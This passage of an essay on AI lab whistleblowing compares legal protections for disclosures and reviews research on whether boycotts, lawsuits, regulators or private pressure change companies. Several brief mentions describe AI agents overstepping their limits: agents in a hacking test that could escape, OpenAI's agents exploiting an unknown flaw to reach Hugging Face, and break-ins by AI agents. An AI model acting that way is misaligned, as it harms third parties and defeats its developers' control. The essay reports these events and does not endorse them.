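Suppose a safety engineer at a large AI developer reasonably believes that agents in a hacking test could escape and cause more than $1 billion of damage. She knows of no US law the company has broken. She sends the same memo to the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator and a journalist. In the EU column, she works in Paris and reasonably believes that the company has failed to assess the risk as the AI Act requires.

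| Recipient | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Protected through the company's internal channel; less certain for a private note to one director | Protected through the internal channel | Probably protected as an internal report |
| A regulator | Protected if she writes to the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if she writes to the AI Office or a competent national authority | Protected if she writes to a federal agency |
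| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Protected only if the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports | Probably not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected if authorities have failed to act in time, the public faces imminent danger, or an official report would risk retaliation or be futile | Not protected |

Sending the memo to all four could weaken her position. In California, the company could say that it dismissed her for writing to the journalist and would have done so even if she had never contacted the attorney general, and a court might well believe it.

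It is odd that these laws leave out the evaluator. A group like METR could probably understand the memo faster than a state lawyer, and may already have permission to see the company's systems. But legislators wrote the laws for reports to someone with either official power or authority inside the company, and an evaluator usually has neither.

If the company had told investors that its tests were secure, she could also write to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law would then protect her as someone reporting possible securities fraud, and she might qualify for a reward.

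### The employers' case for confidentiality

Labs have reasons for secrecy unrelated to hiding misconduct. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face. An employee who described such a flaw to a journalist before it was fixed could help criminals attack other companies. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

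Labs also have trade secrets to protect. A lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding a better training method that a competitor could describe in a page. Leaks can also damage safety work, as the three OpenAI researchers said of the article in The Information. Companies will be slow to discuss shared limits on their models if they expect to read about the discussions in the press.

The argument from trust is easy to abuse, but it has some merit. Engineers are more likely to write an honest account of a failure if they expect it to stay among colleagues. When they fear leaks, they stop writing things down or use disappearing messages, as Ilya Sutskever did to send his memos about Altman. Directors, regulators and courts then have fewer records to examine.

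California's SB 53 lets companies redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. But it forbids contracts and policies that prevent employees from making protected disclosures, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

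A company has a much stronger case for withholding information from a journalist than from an official who has to keep it confidential. Its case is also fairly weak against an evaluator it invited in who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company can still insist on limits, such as a list of what staff may share and a manager who approves exceptions. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind, and the company said it agreed.

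## Does formal action change more than criticism does?

The argument that insiders should prefer formal action has four premises:

1. A company can ignore criticism, because nobody has a legal duty to answer it.
2. A company cannot ignore a binding decision.
3. Insiders can reach the people who make binding decisions.
4. Changes won through binding decisions last longer than changes won through criticism.

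If formal action changes more than criticism does, an insider who wants to change an AI lab should lobby the board, sue, or complain to a regulator, and let others write open letters.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on how likely each route is to succeed and how large a change it could bring. A lawsuit with a 2% chance of producing a permanent order may be worth less than a letter with a 25% chance of producing a promise that lasts six years. Nobody has measured these chances for AI labs, but researchers have studied hundreds of boycotts, protests, frauds and private requests at other companies, and their results partly test each premise.

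### How often companies give way to criticism

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of listed American companies that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Of the 144 companies, 53 conceded, according to a summary from King's business school in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. An earlier fall in sales made no clear difference to whether companies conceded. King concluded that managers worry more about the company's reputation than about lost revenue.

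Other counts are lower. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) puts the success rate at about a quarter. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that the company accepted the protesters' demands in about 22% of 210 boycotts. The first premise is therefore too strong, since a substantial minority of companies gave way to people with no legal power over them. But most did not. King's sample also makes boycotts look more successful than they are, because it leaves out any that the national newspapers ignored. Coverage may also partly reflect how serious a complaint is, in which case journalists and managers could be responding to the same facts.

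King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured what boycotts cost companies on the stock market. He estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market over 239 days before the boycott. He then used this relationship to predict their return on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after. The gap between the real return and the prediction is the abnormal return:

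abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is the shares' usual sensitivity to the market, and a is their usual return when the market is flat. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%. A company whose shares rise by only 0.5% then has an abnormal return of −0.7%. King left out cases where the company had other important news at the same time, such as an earnings announcement.

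Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the boycott announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. Large sponsoring organisations, demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought more coverage but did not affect the initial fall.

King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had earlier examined 342 protests against companies that The New York Times covered over 28 years. BYU News' *BYU study* reports that share prices fell by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, and by a tenth of a percent for every paragraph the newspaper printed. The number of protesters made no difference. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that press coverage also predicts a petition's success better than the number of signatures does. Staff petitions may be an exception, because each signature is a sign that an employee might resign. A company whose share price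 falls has not necessarily conceded anything, and many shares move by 1% on an ordinary day.

Customers seem to have less influence than activists hope. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. She found that consumer campaigns rarely succeeded and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. The article suggests that a company's best response to such a campaign may be to wait for it to pass. King made a similar point in 2017, when so many boycotts were competing for attention that managers could expect each one to leave the news.

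Technology companies have also become better at resisting their own staff. Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that workers now succeed less often, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel in response to worker pressure. A weaker version of the first premise is therefore plausible: a company can usually ignore criticism if it expects the press to lose interest and its staff to stay.

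### Binding decisions that organisations resist

Binding decisions are harder to ignore than criticism, but Pi and colleagues found several organisations that tried to ignore them. In March 2025, when Idaho still had not finished replacing its Medicaid formula, a court held the responsible department in contempt and appointed a special master to supervise it. France's data protection authority fined an Amazon subsidiary €32 million for intrusive monitoring of workers. Amazon appealed and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

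Companies also try to prevent binding decisions. When a job applicant sued Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, the company argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because its customers did the hiring. The court let the case continue, but it was still unresolved three years after the applicant sued.

Anthropic was less able to resist when authors sued it for copying their books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that its use of lawfully purchased books was fair, but that its use of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for at least $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the datasets that contained pirated books. Pi and colleagues contrast this with Clearview AI, which has left its European fines largely unpaid. Both disputes involved good evidence and organised opposition, but only the book authors could go to a court with power over the company.

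American courts can enforce orders against OpenAI, Google and Meta as readily as against Anthropic, because these companies also have offices, money and many customers in the United States. A lab that hopes to sell shares to the public would also have trouble explaining to investors why it was defying a court. But a binding decision can be narrow. The copyright settlement changed which books Anthropic could keep, and left it free to train models on books it had bought.

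A board's decision is less secure than a court's, as Sam Altman's return to OpenAI showed, so the second premise is more reliable for courts than for boards.

### Whether insiders can reach the people who decide

Insiders often have evidence that officials lack. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Business Ethics (2010), the companies' internal governance uncovered 64 of the 216 cases, and other people and organisations uncovered the remaining 152.

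| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| A law firm | 3% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which can punish securities fraud, exposed far fewer cases than employees did. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues found that before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, people with an explicit duty to detect fraud discovered only 35% of cases. Their share rose to slightly more than half afterwards, which suggests that legislators can make formal oversight work better.

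The researchers could include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. They identified who exposed each fraud, which doesn't show whether that person went to a regulator or a newspaper. Among employees who helped expose a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

Fraud is also illegal, so an official who receives evidence of it has a law to enforce. Many insiders at AI labs object to conduct that no law forbids. Even Elon Musk, who had a complaint a court could hear, lost because he filed it too late.

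Officials may also be reluctant to act. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often have more reason to rely on powerful AI companies than to restrain them, because the technology adds to national power. Katyal had earlier thought legislators were too reluctant to deal with biased algorithms for the public to depend on them alone, and recommended codes of conduct, assessments of a system's effects on people, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's lawsuit and the American and European inquiries of 2026 show that governments will sometimes confront the largest labs, but much of this action happened only because of break-ins by AI agents.

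The third premise is the weakest of the four. Almost any insider can send a complaint to an official, but many will find that no law applies or that the official is unwilling to enforce the one that does.

### Whether the changes last

No large study has compared whether changes last longer when insiders win them through criticism or through formal action. The closest evidence comes from McDonnell, King and Soule, who followed 300 of the largest US companies from 1993 to 2009. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up a committee on social responsibility or publish a report on the subject. Over the period, the share of companies with a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share with a report rose from almost zero to about 26%.

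Activists had no legal means of keeping these committees and reports in place, but Kellogg Insight describes them as usually permanent. King attributes this to the experts a company has to hire to produce such a report, sometimes former activists, who go on arguing for the cause from inside. For years, Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After campus protests in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct, began auditing the factories and set up a committee. It later became one of the retail companies most open to activists.

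These figures need some caution because social responsibility reports were becoming fashionable anyway, and a company can publish one every year without changing what it sells. The examples from AI labs are mixed. Public criticism preceded OpenAI's creation of a safety and security committee, whose powers California later protected in its agreement with the company. But OpenAI also broke up several safety teams whose members could have been the internal advocates King describes.

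Formal victories can be fragile too. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition, and five years later a lawsuit accused the police of getting around the ban. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to treat enforcing a victory as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure.

The fourth premise is probably still right in one respect. California's attorney general can enforce the conditions that OpenAI accepted in 2025, whereas nobody could enforce Google's pledge on weapons. But this advantage lasts only while attorneys general remain interested, and the agreement is too recent for anyone to know whether they will.

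### From boycotted companies to AI labs

Most of these studies concern large listed companies, and much of the data is more than 15 years old. AI labs differ from those companies in their ownership, their staff and the kind of change their critics want.

OpenAI has no public share price for a protest to lower. Its largest investors can speak to Altman directly, so a private assurance may matter more to them than a newspaper article. But a lab that keeps raising money has to persuade investors each time, and a scandal during a funding round could do far more damage than a 1% fall in the share price. Investors can also force out a chief executive, as they did at Uber. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, but their founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot easily replace the managers.

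King also found that companies with spare financial resources were better able to avoid a fall in their share price. The richest labs should therefore find it easier than most companies to wait out a campaign.

His findings about reputation probably apply to AI labs better than those about share prices. According to the Kellogg School, boycotts of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside the rankings. The leading labs are famous, so a dispute among a few dozen of their employees can become national news, which would rarely happen at a little-known company.

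None of the boycott studies measured the threat of losing employees, which may be the strongest pressure on an AI lab. Researchers can hurt a lab by leaving because they are scarce, but they may not want to leave, and Reis notes that AI workers' resistance seems to have weakened in recent years.

As with staff letters and press disclosures, whether a company gives in probably depends most on how much it is asked to do. Boycotters often ask for something that is easy to grant. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to a Toyota advertisement that showed a black man with the company's logo inlaid in his tooth. Toyota withdrew it and said it would raise its spending on minority businesses by 35%.

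Pi and colleagues found that visible, well-organised campaigns could fail when they challenged an organisation's central interests over harm that had not yet happened. For example, the signatories of a 2023 open letter asked labs to pause their largest AI experiments, with no substantial result. A success rate of about a quarter may be a fair guide for staff who want a company to remove a contract clause, but it is far too optimistic for a campaign to slow AI development.

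### Criticism as a stage of formal action

Many campaigners see public criticism and formal action as stages of one process rather than alternatives. In their view, publicity brings out evidence, encourages other witnesses and gives officials a political reason to act. An attorney general who ignores a national scandal will probably have to explain why, which may never happen with a private letter.

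There is some statistical support for this view. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study of companies' political connections after activists organised boycotts against them. Politicians returned a larger share of the companies' campaign donations and invited them to fewer congressional hearings, and the government awarded them fewer contracts. A company can therefore lose official favour because of criticism, even if no agency opens a case. That loss could hurt a lab that sells to governments and lobbies over regulation more than a fine would.

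Campaigners can also create new formal powers. In Germany, civil society groups opposed a police data analysis system in the state of Hesse for five years, until the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law that authorised it. In the United States, people targeted by deepfake abuse campaigned with public interest groups for what became the Take It Down Act, a federal law against such abuse. The American case is encouraging for insiders who object to lawful conduct, because the campaign gave officials a law to enforce.

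Protest may also make staff better organised. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) used data on activism by technology workers and found that protests over social issues made labour activism, about the workers' own jobs, more likely at the same company six months to a year later. The researchers argue that the early protests create solidarity among participants and conflict with managers. If the workers then form a recognised union, US law requires the company to bargain with it over pay and conditions. But the study measured further activism, not concessions, so it does not show that persistent workers got more of what they wanted.

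Someone who prefers formal action can accept nearly all of this. If publicity works by prompting an official to act, it is still the official's decision that changes the company, and insiders should judge their criticism by whether it leads to such a decision. Formal action also doesn't always need publicity. Erika Cheung's complaint about Theranos brought inspectors to its laboratory before the first newspaper article appeared. Going public early can do harm by warning a company before investigators have secured its records.

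This reply fails where criticism was enough, as it was with OpenAI's exit agreements. The two-stage process describes some cases well, including the sale of .org, where months of protest preceded the attorney general's letter, but it isn't a general rule. An insider with strong evidence of a crime may do better to start with the regulator.

### The case for quiet influence

Another view is that insiders achieve the most by raising concerns privately inside the lab. A manager can then act on a warning without appearing to give in. The employee keeps their job, their access to information and a chance of being heard next time. Comparisons of famous cases leave out most of these successes.

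Some of the best evidence comes from investors. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) uses the confidential records of a large institutional investor that privately pressed US companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Between 1999 and 2009, the investor made 2,152 efforts to influence 613 companies through letters, calls, meetings and votes. The success rate was 18%, according to portfolio institutional (2018), and success typically took two or three approaches and a year and a half.

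Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) reports that the successful efforts were associated with an abnormal return of 7.1%, so investors do not seem to have suffered when managers agreed. It is harder to tell whether the changes caused the gain, because well-run companies may both listen to shareholders and perform better.

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained nearly two million reports that staff at about a thousand US public companies had made through hotlines and other internal systems. Companies whose staff used these systems more tended to have less legal trouble later. Companies with use one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies vary) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. But the reports may not have prevented the lawsuits, since staff are more likely to use a hotline at a company they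 trust, and such companies may be sued less anyway. Hotlines are also better suited to complaints about theft or harassment by a colleague than to objections to the chief executive's strategy.

An ordinary employee has much less power than a large investor, which can vote or sell its shares and can pay people to keep asking for years. Persistence seems to be essential. In a study summarised by the asset manager Mirova, a single letter, call or meeting succeeded only about 1% of the time. Alex Turner's private proposal for Google's military contracts failed.

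The possibility of publicity may also help private requests succeed. Dimson and colleagues found that companies with reputational concerns were more likely to agree. In the published version of *Active ownership*, they also report that collaboration among activists raised the success rate on environmental and social issues. Employees can collaborate too, but a large group will struggle to keep its requests private.

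The 18% success rate does not show that quiet influence achieves more than the alternatives. It is slightly lower than the rates for boycotts, though the comparison means little because the investor and the boycotters wanted different things. Many insiders also try quiet influence and give up on it. For example, the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study were more likely to go outside the organisation with their last report than with their first.

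Quiet influence is a sensible first step when managers would want to know about a problem. It is much less promising when they already know and have decided to carry on. Outsiders cannot check a private promise, so if managers break it, the insider has to accept the breach or go public.

### Who holds insiders to account

A different objection is that insiders may have too much influence. Nobody elects AI researchers, who are few, highly paid and unrepresentative of the people their work affects. The small minority of Google's employees who signed the Maven letter helped change how the company dealt with an elected government's armed forces. Reis regards AI workers as geopolitical actors and wants them to have more opportunities to act on their values, but she says little about what should happen when those values conflict with the public's.

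Organised pressure also serves many causes. In King's sample of boycotts from 1990 to 2005, religious grievances were the most common (23%), ahead of racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%). Anyone who wants companies to give way to determined minorities has to accept that some of those minorities will have aims they dislike. Abdalla goes further than most and argues for a radical flank, a group whose harsher tactics can make moderate demands look reasonable, but it matters more who chose the tactics, and on whose behalf, as they get harsher.

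Defenders of insiders reply that nobody elected the executives of AI labs either, and that executives have far more power. People who sign a letter or resign cannot give orders to anyone. Managers, legislators and the public can still reject their views, and the Pentagon was free to find other companies for Maven. The law also limits the formal routes, and voters can replace an attorney general.

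This defends ordinary employees well, but insiders with unusual power less well. Four directors were enough to put OpenAI's survival at risk, and Musk could afford years of litigation against a competitor. A researcher whom a lab cannot replace may also win a concession that most colleagues oppose.

Some limits would be reasonable for all of them. Insiders should describe their evidence accurately and disclose any financial interest in the outcome. They should share technical details that could help an attacker only with people who can keep those details secure. If they refuse work, they should refuse openly, because managers cannot answer an objection they don't know about, and work they secretly do badly could hurt users. None of these limits would have prevented the Maven letter, the disclosure of OpenAI's exit agreements or Cheung's complaint about Theranos.
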